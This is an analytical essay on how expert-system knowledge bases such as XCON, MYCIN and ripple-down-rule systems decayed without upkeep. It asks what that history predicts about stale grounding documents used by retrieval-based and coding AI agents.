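# What the decay of expert-system knowledge bases predicts for retrieval-grounded agents

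## Expert systems, retrieval-grounded agents and the prediction to be tested

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying human-written rules to the facts of a case. Such programs dominated artificial intelligence in the 1980s. Hospitals and companies built them to diagnose infections, interpret lung tests and configure computers, but many later abandoned them. One common explanation is that the world the rules described kept changing, and keeping the rules current cost more than anyone would pay. Today's AI agents, which are language models that take actions such as searching or editing files to complete a task, also rely on text that somebody has to keep current. If the cost of upkeep led owners to abandon expert systems, agents should run into the same problem.

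### How an expert system reasons

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds if-then rules, and the inference engine is the general program that applies them. The engine could be reused with different rules. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how his group at Stanford built PUFF, a program that interprets breathing tests. They took MYCIN, an earlier program for diagnosing infections, removed its rules about infectious disease, and used what remained as the engine for 55 rules about lungs.

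The facts of the current case are in a working memory that every rule can read and change. In *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, Davis and King trace a toy system with two rules and a five-item memory. Rule 1 adds the symbol BB if the memory contains DD and an expression beginning with EE. Rule 2 adds CC and then DD if the memory contains XX. At the start, the memory holds QQ, (EE FF), XX, RR and SS.

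The engine repeats a cycle of matching, choosing and firing. On the first pass Rule 1 fails, because there is no DD, while Rule 2 matches on XX. The engine fires Rule 2, CC and DD go in at the front, and RR and SS drop off the far end. On the second pass both rules match, since XX is still there and DD has now joined (EE FF). The engine therefore has to choose, a step that the field calls conflict resolution. This one simply takes the first match in a fixed order, so Rule 1 fires and BB enters the memory. (MYCIN and PUFF worked in the other direction: they started from a possible conclusion and looked for rules that would establish it.)

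Rule 1 doesn't refer to Rule 2, but in this run it cannot fire until Rule 2 has. Anyone who renames DD in Rule 2 will disable Rule 1 without getting an error message. This dependency is easy to see with two rules, but keeping track of such dependencies among several thousand takes dedicated work.

### Why builders put the power in the knowledge, and who wrote it

Mark Stefik recalls in *From Early Knowledge Systems to Distributed Intelligence* that earlier AI research worked on chess, logic puzzles and toy worlds, and relied on search and clever inference. Feigenbaum's group concluded from DENDRAL, their program for working out chemical structures, that general problem-solvers were too weak. They argued that the same is true of people, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. A program's power must therefore come mainly from the specialist's knowledge, and only secondarily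 from its method of inference. *Knowledge-Based Systems* (1985), a set of tutorial slides, advised programmers: "Don't tell the program what to do, tell it what to know."

Most of that knowledge was not in textbooks, so a specialist called a knowledge engineer had to draw it out of experts in conversation and turn it into rules. For PUFF, the engineers worked through 100 chosen cases with a lung physiologist at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. They then tested the program on 150 new cases, where it agreed with the expert roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match they required. All this took less than 50 hours of the expert's time, which is remarkably little, but that figure covers only the first version and not the work of maintaining it in later years.

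Davis and King list ease of change among the reasons designers chose rules, but the routine for changing them was laborious. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on the building of MYCIN, describes it. The expert proposes a rule, the engineer enters it and reruns old cases to see what it has broken, the two discuss any damage, and the expert then tries new cases until something else fails. MYCIN's builders also had to qualify their assumption that an expert could write a new rule without examining the others. Some experts needed to see similar rules before they could decide how much certainty to attach to a new one, and sometimes they also had to understand how the engine would use it. So a small correction could require two skilled people and a fair grasp of the existing rules.

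### How an agent gets its knowledge

A language model stores knowledge in its weights, the numbers set during training. This knowledge stops at a cutoff date and leaves out private material such as a firm's internal documents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists both limits among its reasons for supplying outside text. Retraining is a poor way to keep up because, according to *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026), the tools, programming interfaces and house conventions that agents depend on change faster than models can be retrained. Developers therefore rely on grounding, which means giving the model outside text that its answers or actions are supposed to be based on.

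All such text reaches the model through the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent of this kind as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that assembles the prompt, runs the tools and feeds the results back. The text varies in who wrote it and what causes the harness to insert it.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a question triggers the insertion. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, gives the usual steps. Beforehand, software splits the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software converts that too, finds the chunks with the most similar vectors and puts them in the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic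 AI* expresses the whole as a sum:

$$P(a \mid q, \mathcal{D}) = \sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} P(a \mid q, d)\, P_{\text{ret}}(d \mid q, \mathcal{D})$$

The probability of answer *a* to question *q* depends on how likely the model is to give *a* after reading each document *d* in the collection, weighted by how likely the retriever is to pick *d*. Neither factor accounts for whether *d* is still true. An old policy and its replacement will use nearly the same words, so a similarity search will give them similar scores. In the variant called agentic RAG, the model decides what to look up, so it can at least search again.

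Coding agents read instruction files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md at the start of every session, without a query. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) describes their usual contents as project conventions and build commands. Loading the whole file avoids retrieval errors, but it also puts any outdated line into every session, whether or not the line bears on the task. Some agents also load skills, which are packaged procedures that enter the prompt only when relevant. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* describes organizations writing their own skills to record internal processes, compliance requirements and "institutional knowledge". The engineers who met with the lung physiologist wanted to record very similar knowledge.

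Agent memory is a store of facts that the agent writes during use and retrieves later. It may hold records of past attempts or procedures that once worked. Software writes each entry, and quite possibly no person has ever read it.

### Four faults that look alike

Suppose a shop's help agent tells a customer that she has 30 days to return a coat when the shop allows 14. The page on returns may be stale, meaning that it was correct when written but the shop has since shortened the period and left the old page in the collection. The page may have been wrong from the start because the clerk who typed it misread the policy. The knowledge may be missing, so that the model filled the gap with a plausible number. Or the retriever may have fetched knowledge for the wrong question, such as an accurate page about wholesale customers.

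The customer cannot tell these failures apart, but each needs a different repair. A stale page needs someone to watch for policy changes, a wrong page needs a check when it is written, and a missing page needs an author. If the retriever picked the wrong page, editing that page does not help. A page that was wrong from the start gets no worse through neglect, but stale pages accumulate as policies change, and missing pages accumulate as the shop starts selling things that no page covers. Finding errors in a document is therefore not enough to show drift, the growing gap between a knowledge base and the world it describes. The researcher also needs to know what was true when the text was written.

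XCON, Digital Equipment's program for configuring computers, is a precedent for sorting faults in this way. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that its maintainers separated incorrect knowledge, incomplete knowledge and faulty input, and made a specific person responsible for each.

Some failures fall under none of the four headings. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) examined tasks that agents had failed by only one to four tests, to see whether one more piece of information would have let them pass. In one task, the agent had to write code that renewed a login token before it expired, but it wrote a retry for after expiry instead. None of the near misses the study describes was caused by the lack of a fact that an instruction file could have supplied. An agent with flawless documents can still write bad code, so a test of staleness has to allow for such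 failures.

### The prediction

Carried over to agents, the upkeep explanation comes to three claims:

1. Curated grounding drifts unless someone keeps paying for upkeep.
2. Upkeep fails first where nobody owns the text. Ownership here means that a named person or group has the duty, the skill and the authority to keep it correct.
3. A system given stale knowledge uses it without noticing.

The first claim would be wrong if neglected files stayed accurate, perhaps because people put only slow-changing things in them. Testing this requires comparing the text of the files with what it describes. Counting edits is not enough, because a file that nobody has touched for a year may still be right.

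Testing the second claim requires comparing owned and unowned text. So far the evidence is anecdotal. In KMWorld's *You Don't Need 47 Agents*, an engineering manager says her team's agents were great for a month, until people complained that the review agent was enforcing standards the team had dropped. "Nobody remembered to update it," she says. This is the failure the claim describes, but it is one account from an unnamed manager, with no owned system for comparison.

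The third claim is true of expert systems almost by construction. The engine only compares rules with the contents of working memory, so if XX stops being a good reason to add DD, the toy system cannot detect the change. Whether the claim holds for agents is an open question. It matters because if the first claim holds and the third does not, drift is a nuisance that the agent itself will report.

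### Who has drawn the comparison, and who rejects it

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) make the argument most directly in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. They discuss "lessons", the rules that a coding agent stores after a failure to avoid repeating it. They call expert systems a cautionary tale because even knowledge bases written by experts grew inconsistent, their rules interacted unpredictably, and maintenance became costly. They argue that agents make this worse by generating candidate lessons faster than people can validate and reconcile them. For example, a lesson that doubles a program's timeouts to cope with a slow web service is good advice only until someone repairs the service. They want each lesson to have an owner, a scope, triggers for review and tests of whether it still works. The paper is a research agenda, so it shows that the concern is reasonable but doesn't measure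 how large the problem is.

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, also compares the two periods and lists expensive maintenance, along with brittleness and lack of common sense, among the reasons people came to see expert systems as a failure. However, he is mostly concerned with booms and research funding. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (2025), a paper on dementia care, draws from MYCIN and a later medical system, PEIRS, the practical lesson that domain experts must be able to correct an AI system's knowledge piece by piece as medicine changes.

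The clearest rejection comes from Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), who write in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that describing a language model as a more advanced knowledge-based system misses a fundamental difference. Language models lack the older systems' "Tell" operation, which let a person add a fact that the system would keep. A fact placed in the prompt lasts only for the session, and changing the weights means costly retraining. This is right about the model, but it barely weakens the prediction, which concerns the documents around the model. If nobody can reliably add a lasting fact to the model, corrections have to go in the external store, and its upkeep matters more.

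A more serious challenge is that the comparison may hold but expert systems may have failed for a different reason. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that they failed because if-then rules could capture only the shallowest layer of what experts know. On this account, better maintenance would not have saved them, and language models have already avoided the same failure because they are not confined to explicit rules. Shallow rules and poor maintenance can both be true explanations. Shallow rules would explain why expert systems never spread to most of what experts do, but not why an owner would abandon a system that had been working well. Only the records of such systems can show how often that happened and why.

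### Differences that could break the analogy

Editing one rule in an expert system can disable another, but a paragraph about returns will not disable a paragraph about shipping, so part of the old maintenance work may have disappeared. *BC Protocol* (2026) argues that 1980s knowledge engineering failed to scale because of the if-then format and the symbolic programs that used it, and expects natural language to make the work feasible again. But the if-then format also let MYCIN's tools compare a new rule with every existing rule that reached a conclusion about the same thing, and report contradictions. Free text allows no such mechanical check, although a language model can read two passages and look for a conflict. *Executable Code Knowledge* (2026) found that up-to-date written rules did as well as its own more elaborate format at telling agents which command to run to validate their work.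 Their weakness, it argues, is that a line in a text file normally has no link to the code it describes, so no program can check whether the line is still valid.

Unlike the inference engine, the model also contains knowledge from its training. It might recognize that an instruction is outdated and flag it, in which case the third claim fails. This seems most likely for public facts that changed before the model's training ended. For later changes, the weights may be at least as out of date as the document. A shop's return period was probably never in the training data, so the model has nothing to check the page against. Because people use grounding for exactly this kind of private or recent material, the difference is weaker than it first appears.

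The last difference, and the one that would trouble the 1980s builders most, is that the software can now edit its own documents. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) expects language models to make skills easier to create and maintain. Ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the things in a domain and how they relate, have long been hard to keep up to date. The developer Prasenjit Sarkar, quoted in Latent Space's *Ontologies Are So Back*, argues that "the maintenance problem changes character" when an agent revises the definitions as it works, though he adds that it remains hard. Krentsel and colleagues would answer that there are too few people to check what the agents write, and that ease of writing was never the problem. How well an agent can maintain its documents depends largely on where the evidence of a change can be found. An agent can compare an instruction file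 with the code in the same project and correct a command that no longer exists. But if the shop's manager decided this morning to allow 14 days, the agent cannot learn this from any file until somebody writes it down.

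## The XCON record at Digital Equipment Corporation

XCON is the best-documented case of expert-system maintenance. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used it from 1980 to check customers' orders and plan how the parts would fit together. XCON kept giving good answers for years while its rules became harder to change, which is evidence against the view that drift simply ruins knowledge bases.

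### The task and the first rules

Digital sold its VAX computers with a long list of options, so most machines that left its plants were one of a kind. Employees called technical editors had to find the missing or incompatible parts in each order and draw a plan for the technicians who assembled the machine. Several attempts to automate the job with ordinary programs had failed. In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University recalls taking up the problem in December 1978. He wrote R1, the program that Digital called XCON.

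The program used a database of 420 components, with about eight facts on each, and rules about how components could go together. McDermott's technical report *R1* (1980) gives many examples of these rules. For instance, one master tape drive could control up to seven slave drives. If an order had more than seven slaves, the configurer had to add a part called a formatter to turn one of them into a master.

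The first version had about 250 rules, took three person-months to write and handled simple orders correctly. Handling complex orders brought the total to about 750 rules, so the exceptions took twice as many rules as the basic task. The experts had assured McDermott that they had told him everything relevant, but when they saw the program's plans, they asked how it could have done such things and supplied conditions that now seemed obvious to everyone.

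In the autumn of 1979, six experts examined R1's plans for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital began using the program in January 1980 and expected it to get at least 90 percent of orders right before long. Instead, between May and December, Digital's plants filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The causes divided fairly evenly into wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, faulty input and confusion by the person reporting. The first three are faults in the stored knowledge, so such faults affected roughly a quarter of all orders.

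McDermott attributed these faults to inexperience, because R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Most of them were therefore probably gaps and errors present from the start. But Digital's categories did not include rules that had once been right and later became wrong, so we cannot tell from the reports how much of the trouble was drift.

One fault lay in how R1 handled incomplete orders, not in its knowledge of the products. R1 added the missing parts to every incomplete order, which was one of the main reasons for building it. The plants instead assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest, so R1's plans were useless to them for the fifth of orders that arrived incomplete. No one on the project knew this until a plant manager complained, and the fix took about 50 new rules.

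### The handover and the growth of the rule base

Digital formed a group to take over the program from Carnegie Mellon. By December 1980 it had 12 people: a manager, three who collected component data, five who maintained and extended the rules, and three who arranged for information to reach the right departments. The rule writers took about three months on average to become proficient in OPS5, the language in which the rules were written.

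Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at Digital, writes in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that the company's XCON group needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could take over maintenance. Most of its members were engineers with no background in AI. XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system, so Digital had to train another group for XSEL, a program that helped salespeople choose components. It then set up a formal course that took each new maintainer about a year, with fourteen weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship building expert systems at a university or in one of Digital's own AI groups. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned that a system without updates would quickly become obsolete.

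By 1987 XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, according to Soloway, Bachant and Jensen in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987). That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 60 a week.

| Date | Rules | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980 | about 750 | R1 enters regular use | McDermott |
| June 1980 | about 500 | Carnegie Mellon has rewritten the program | McDermott |
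| December 1980 | about 850 | New abilities and missing knowledge added | McDermott |
| About 1981 | about 1,000 | Digital's group takes over maintenance | Polit |
| 1984 | 2,500 | XCON covers all VAX-11 systems made in the United States | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital is writing a successor in a new language | Soloway and colleagues |

The number of rules dipped in 1980, when McDermott and three colleagues rewrote the program in about four person-months. The new version did slightly more than the old one with two-thirds of the rules. Part of the saving came from a better rule language, but about 150 rules disappeared because the team removed redundancy, replaced groups of specific rules with general ones, and simplified the method. McDermott concluded that a program like R1 has to grow piece by piece, that this growth makes its knowledge base convoluted and hard to read, and that R1 would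 probably need more than one rewrite. Some of the 6,200 rules it had in 1987 may have been unnecessary for the same reasons.

Meanwhile, XCON was worth its cost to Digital. Soloway and colleagues called its performance satisfactory in the same abstract that reports it was getting harder to change. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a page of teaching material, gives 80,000 orders processed by 1986, an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent and savings of about $25 million a year. Course notes from the University of Auckland put Digital's own claim at about $40 million a year, against a development cost of many millions. Neither source explains how the savings were calculated, so they are best read as "tens of millions", though even the lower figure would pay for a large maintenance group.

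The XCON record is good evidence that upkeep can limit drift when an owner pays for it, but weaker evidence that upkeep fails without an owner, since XCON always had one after the handover.

### Why a new rule can change what the old rules do

McDermott at first found R1 easy to correct. When it made a mistake, he found the rule responsible, asked an expert what the expert would have done differently and why, copied the rule, and added a condition to the copy. He called this rule splitting. According to his technical report, harmful side effects were rare and usually stayed within one subtask. But R1 then had 772 rules, about eight per subtask, and McDermott had written most of them himself.

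Rule splitting works because of the way the engine chooses when several rules match. If one match uses all the facts that another uses and at least one more, the engine fires the rule with more facts, on the assumption that it covers a special case. Two of R1's rules for installing power supplies, slightly simplified, show how this works:

- **Rule 2:** if a module of any type is in a cabinet, the cabinet has space for that module's power supply, and a power supply is available, put the power supply in the space.
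- **Rule 7:** if the module is a unibus adaptor (which connects the computer to peripheral devices), the other conditions of Rule 2 hold, and a voltage regulator is available, put in both the power supply and the regulator.

Both rules match a unibus adaptor. Rule 7 uses one more fact, the regulator, so the engine fires Rule 7 and the machine gets its regulator. Only Rule 2 matches any other module.

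Now suppose Digital introduces a short cabinet that holds power supplies in a different position. (The example is invented, but R1 used this mechanism.) A maintainer splits Rule 2 to make Rule X: if a module of any type is in a short cabinet, there is space, and a power supply is available, then put the power supply in the new position.

1. The maintainer tests Rule X on an ordinary module in a short cabinet. Rules 2 and X both match. Rule X uses everything that Rule 2 uses plus the description of the cabinet, so the engine fires Rule X and the plan is correct.
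2. Later an order arrives with a unibus adaptor in a short cabinet, and Rule 7 matches as well. Rule 7 uses the regulator, which Rule X ignores, while Rule X uses the cabinet description, which Rule 7 ignores. Neither set of facts contains the other, so the preference for special cases cannot decide between them and the engine falls back on some other tie-break.
3. If the engine fires Rule X, the power supply fills the space. Rule 7 requires an empty space, so it no longer matches, and the regulator never goes in. If the engine fires Rule 7 instead, the regulator goes in but the power supply ends up in the old position.

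Both plans are wrong, although nobody has changed Rule 7 and Rule X passed its test. To fix them, the maintainer has to add another rule for unibus adaptors in short cabinets, which requires knowing that Rule 7 exists. The maintainer has to know about every other special case in the subtask for the same reason. A subtask with eight rules contains 28 pairs that might interact in this way, and one with sixteen contains 120.

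The order of work was also implicit in the rules' conditions. Each R1 rule starts with two conditions: the current subtask must be active, and no more recent subtask can be active. R1 leaves a subtask through a rule whose only conditions are those two. Because this closing rule is more general than all the others in the subtask, the engine fires it only when no other rule matches. No rule states that R1 should finish the work before leaving, so someone who read the closing rule by itself would take it for an instruction to leave immediately.

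Mistakes in the order of work can pass without an error message because R1 has no general test of whether a subtask has achieved its purpose. When no ordinary rule matches, a closing rule ends the subtask and the program moves on. But many rules depend on facts that earlier subtasks produce. For example, R1 cannot work out the length of a unibus until it has assigned the equipment boxes to cabinets. If a new rule started the later subtask too early, the rules that rely on that length would not match, and the closing rule would end the subtask with their work undone.

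Rerunning old orders, the usual check after a change, catches only some of the errors the change introduces. McDermott traced 20 sample orders and found that, excluding the rules that print the results, about a third of the rules fired on every order and another third fired on none. A change could disable any rule in the unused third without altering any of the 20 plans.

Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call XCON's maintenance "a nightmare" and extend the complaint to large rule-based systems in general. Rules in such systems usually do not state their function, which makes them hard to understand and modify, and the results are hard to predict when the engine chooses among rules by implicit criteria. They proposed that a rule name only the operation to perform, such as displaying a car's status, and that the ways of carrying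 out that operation be stored separately, with an explicit method for choosing among them. A maintainer could then see what a rule was for without having to infer it from many other rules.

### RIME and AT&T's different choice

In response, Digital began rewriting XCON in RIME, a new rule-based language. According to a later account by engineers at AT&T, Digital's product knowledge had become too complex for any one person to maintain, so the team devised ways to divide the rules into modules and let each maintainer specialize in part of the product range. This directly addresses the interaction problem, because Rule X is much less likely to surprise anyone if a maintainer can know every rule in one module and rules in other modules cannot interfere.

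In 1987, Soloway and colleagues compared XCON with its successor, XCON-in-RIME, to judge whether the new version might be easier to maintain. Digital was still writing the successor, so the evaluation could assess how the design would respond to changes, but not how much work several years of real product changes would take. Digital stayed in the field, and Barker and O'Connor's *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989) reviewed a decade of lessons from building a core set of configuration systems.

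AT&T faced the same task for telephone switching and transmission equipment, and its engineers knew XCON's history. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) cite Digital's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, and add that some of AT&T's products approached that rate. When the work began, the official facts were in engineering drawings that many employees could not read, so staff had reworked them into ordering guides, spreadsheets and small configuration programs, which often stopped matching the drawings.

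The AT&T configurator, PROSE, went into service in August 1990 with a single knowledge base written in C-Classic, a language for describing kinds of objects and the limits on their properties. A typical XCON rule is an instruction to do something next. A C-Classic entry describes what a valid product looks like. One equipment shelf, for example, has seven slots that monitoring cards and signal cards must share. The entry for the shelf includes the constraint

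$$\text{signal cards} \le 7 - \text{monitoring cards}$$

If a user chooses two monitoring cards, the system lowers the limit on signal cards to five. If the user also asks for six signal cards, it reports a contradiction. C-Classic has rules, but they only add facts to a description, and a developer does not have to control the order in which they fire.

C-Classic also checks entries for consistency when a developer loads them, which the engineers compare to a strict programming language catching misused data before a program runs. When AT&T made sweeping changes to one product, the developers edited only the knowledge base, not the software layers above it. The pricing, engineering and customer-service tools all drew on the same entries, so the update reached all of them at once.

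The people reporting these advantages built the system, and they offer no measured comparison with a rule-based version. A consistency check can also miss drift, because a description of a shelf can be free of contradictions even though AT&T no longer makes that shelf. Wright and colleagues regard the timing of changes as the main difficulty, since product changes follow the market and the configurator has to keep up. Part of their solution is to get early notice from the product designers. A better representation makes a change easier and safer to implement once someone knows about it.

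### The arithmetic of decay and repair

A simple model shows how quickly neglect would matter at the rate of change that Digital reported. It is an illustration and not a reconstruction of XCON. Suppose that a share *c* of the entries in a knowledge base becomes invalid each year, that every entry is equally at risk, and that nobody repairs anything. After *t* years the share still valid is

$$(1-c)^t$$

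With *c* = 0.5, half the entries are valid after one year and a quarter after two. Many answers depend on more than one entry, though. If an answer needs *k* entries and they go out of date independently, the probability that all of them are still valid is

$$(1-c)^{kt}$$

For *c* = 0.5, *t* = half a year and *k* = 5, this is 0.5 to the power 2.5, or about 0.18. Fewer than one answer in five is still good after half a year, even though more than 70 percent of the entries are.

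Repair changes the picture. Let *s* be the stale share, *a* the yearly rate at which valid entries go stale, and *r* the yearly rate at which maintainers repair stale ones. Then

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = a(1-s) - rs$$

The first term adds newly stale entries and the second removes repaired ones. The stale share stops moving when the two are equal, which happens at

$$s^* = \frac{a}{a+r}$$

If half the entries go stale in a year, the continuous decay rate *a* is ln 2, or about 0.69. If repair takes a year on average, *r* = 1 and the long-run stale share is 41 percent. If it takes 24 days, *r* is about 15 and the share is 4 percent. An answer that needs five entries has about a 7 percent chance of being sound in the slow case and an 80 percent chance in the fast one. Repair time includes the delay between a change in the world and somebody noticing it, so a team that fixes every reported fault within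 a day can still be slow if reports take months to arrive.

The model gives an absurd result when applied literally to XCON. A typical order in McDermott's 1980 sample used about 200 configuration rules. With *k* = 200, 95 percent accuracy would require a stale share of about 0.03 percent. At *a* = 0.69, Digital's staff would have had to notice and repair each stale rule within about three hours, which no maintenance group does. The accuracy figure also comes from several years later, when XCON was much larger and an order may well have used more rules, which would make the requirement even stricter.

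The main reason for the mismatch is that maintainers can change a rule that is still correct. Soloway and colleagues report that about half the rules changed each year, but adding a special case for a new cabinet may mean editing a rule that is still right for every old cabinet, and tidying up redundant rules changes them without correcting anything. Digital also knew about its new products before customers did, so maintainers could update a rule before the old version affected any order. The rate at which rules caused XCON to make mistakes must have been far below 50 percent a year. The count of changes can also understate the problem, because it omits rules that went stale without anyone noticing.

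The assumption that every rule is equally likely to go stale is also doubtful. If the same half of the rules changed every year because they concerned the newest products, the other half would remain valid indefinitely. After two years without maintenance, 50 percent of the rules would still be valid, rather than the 25 percent the formula gives. Rules also do not go stale independently. One new product can invalidate a dozen rules at once, causing errors in the orders that include that product while the rest stay correct.

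For agents, the number of entries behind an answer matters as much as the rate of decay. An agent that answers a customer from one retrieved page has *k* = 1, so if 4 percent of pages are stale, about 4 percent of its answers will be outdated. A coding agent that follows eight setup instructions in sequence has *k* = 8, and if the same share of instructions is stale, more than a quarter of its attempts would involve at least one outdated step.

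## Medical rule bases and how their errors went unnoticed

When XCON left a part out of a plan, the technicians assembling the machine saw the gap, and their plant filed a report. Medical rule bases often lacked this feedback. A doctor who gets no warning about a drug has no reason to think that one was due. A maintainer who reads the drug rule may be unable to tell whether it is still right, because nobody wrote down the reason for it.

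### The reasoning that MYCIN's rules left out

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reports that MYCIN's rules were hard for people other than their original authors to change, although MYCIN's builders had wanted them to be easy to modify. Clancey studied the rules closely while building GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's knowledge base. He was completely surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. MYCIN had done well in formal evaluations, so its rules had looked like ready-made teaching material.

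One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight. Clancey supplies the steps between the child's age and the advice:

1. In a young child, tetracycline settles in the growing bones.
2. The child's permanent teeth turn black.
3. Black teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
4. The doctor should therefore not give the drug.

MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children contains only an age and the name of a drug. It leaves out the steps that explain how the drug affects teeth. MYCIN can give the right advice without these steps because they are the same for every patient, but a maintainer needs them. Suppose a manufacturer introduced a form of tetracycline that didn't affect teeth (an invented example). A maintainer would have to know about the original drug's effect on teeth to see that the rule needed an exception. Doctors need the reason too. Clancey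 points out that an expert can break a rule in an unusual case because he can reason about what justifies it.

Rule 543 has a similar gap. If a patient has bacterial meningitis, takes corticosteroids, and the evidence so far is only circumstantial, the rule lists three kinds of bacteria as possible causes, with strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. If doctors began using another drug with the same effect, MYCIN would probably need a similar rule for it. Rule 543 mentions only steroids, so nothing in it would lead a maintainer from the new drug to the missing rule.

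Some conditions in MYCIN's rules serve to avoid needless questions rather than to make a medical claim. One rule requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition keeps MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, because its developers assumed that children are not. A maintainer could easily misread it as a finding that alcoholism matters only in adults. The order of conditions within a rule can also matter, because it determines what MYCIN investigates first. MYCIN tries the rules themselves in order of rule number, which is arbitrary. Nothing in the knowledge base shows which of these orders was deliberate.

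The obvious remedy is to record the reasons behind the rules, and Clancey wrote a program to demonstrate this for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It explained the facts used in those rules as steps in a standard course of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation for the rule about alcoholism was that alcoholics can breathe secretions from the mouth and throat into their lungs and have weaker defences.

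However, explanations have no natural stopping point. A full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon involves the theory of chemical bonds. Physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or gave a reason only slowly and tentatively. A recorded reason can also become outdated while the rule stays good. Medical students long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but it still helps students remember the right sign.

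### GARVAN-ES1 and the expert who justifies

The builders of GARVAN-ES1, a thyroid program at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, took a more radical view of missing reasons. The program added comments to laboratory reports to help general practitioners interpret them. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, describes it as one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use and says staff maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989.

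The system produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. As the staff developed it in use, it grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses, according to Gaines and Compton in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*. By then it was difficult to maintain, and the staff could add only about two rules a day. It had roughly a tenth as many rules as XCON had in 1987, for a much narrower task, so a rule base can become hard to maintain well before it has thousands of rules.

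Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, argue that experts justify why a decision is correct and never report how they reached it. The justification varies with the setting in which someone asks for it. It is accurate and adequate in that setting, but problems start when a knowledge engineer stores it as a general rule.

Richards teaches the method with the example of an expert who is asked why an animal is a frog when the only alternative is a leopard. "It croaks" is a good answer until the expert also has to rule out a toad, which croaks too. Nobody had asked how to tell a frog from a toad, so the expert had not lied or forgotten anything. McDermott's experts at Digital likewise supplied "obvious" conditions only after seeing R1's mistakes.

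If experts work out part of each justification on the spot, longer interviews will not produce a complete set of rules. Experience with one thyroid program is not enough to show that experts *never* report their reasoning. But physicians also struggled to explain MYCIN's rules, which is independent evidence for a weaker version of the claim, and that version is reason enough to try a different way of storing rules.

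### How ripple-down rules work

Compton and Jansen's method, called ripple-down rules, stores each correction together with the setting in which the expert made it. Every rule has room for two links, one to follow if its conditions are true of the case and one to follow if they are false. The program works through a case like this:

1. It starts with a default rule that is always true, and takes that rule's conclusion as its provisional answer.
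2. It follows the link to the next rule. If that rule's conditions are true, its conclusion becomes the provisional answer and the program follows the if-true link. Otherwise the answer stays as it was and the program follows the if-false link.
3. When there is no further link, the provisional answer becomes final.
4. If an expert rejects the answer, the expert adds a new rule at the empty link where the program stopped. The new rule's conditions must be true of the new case and false of the earlier cases that the faulty rule had answered correctly.

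Gaines and Compton illustrate a correction with part of the rebuilt thyroid program. In the table below, each rule is labeled with the number of the diagnosis it gives. T3, TSH and FTI are measurements related to thyroid hormones.

| Rule | Conditions | If true, go to | If false, go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 (no thyroid disorder) | always true | Rule 46 | – |
| 46 | T3 high, TSH high, FTI normal, patient on antithyroid drugs | Rule 48 | Rule 32 |
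| 32 | T3 low, FTI low | Rule 11 | Rule 01 |
| 11 | TSH high | empty | empty |

Case 41 is a woman with low T3, low FTI and high TSH, whose record marks her as sick. The default rule gives diagnosis 00. Rule 46 fails because her T3 is low, so the program goes to Rule 32, which succeeds and changes the diagnosis to 32. Rule 11 also succeeds and changes it to 11. No rules remain to be tested on this path, so the program reports diagnosis 11.

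The expert says the diagnosis should be 15. The program displays case 41 next to case 25, the only earlier case that Rule 11 had decided. The two differ in three relevant ways: only case 41 is marked as sick, only case 25 is marked as ovulatory, and only case 41 has a high reading in a separate field for borderline TSH. The expert picks sickness and adds Rule 15 to the if-true link of Rule 11. Rule 15 gives diagnosis 15 if the patient is sick. Case 41 now gets 15, and case 25 still gets 11.

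The program tests the rule "if the patient is sick, give diagnosis 15" only after Rule 46 has failed and Rules 32 and 11 have succeeded. In an ordinary rule base, the same rule would match every sick patient. Its position in the tree supplies the context that the expert took for granted. The tree structure also prevents the interactions between rules that made XCON hard to change, because a new rule can affect only the cases that would otherwise have ended at one particular rule.

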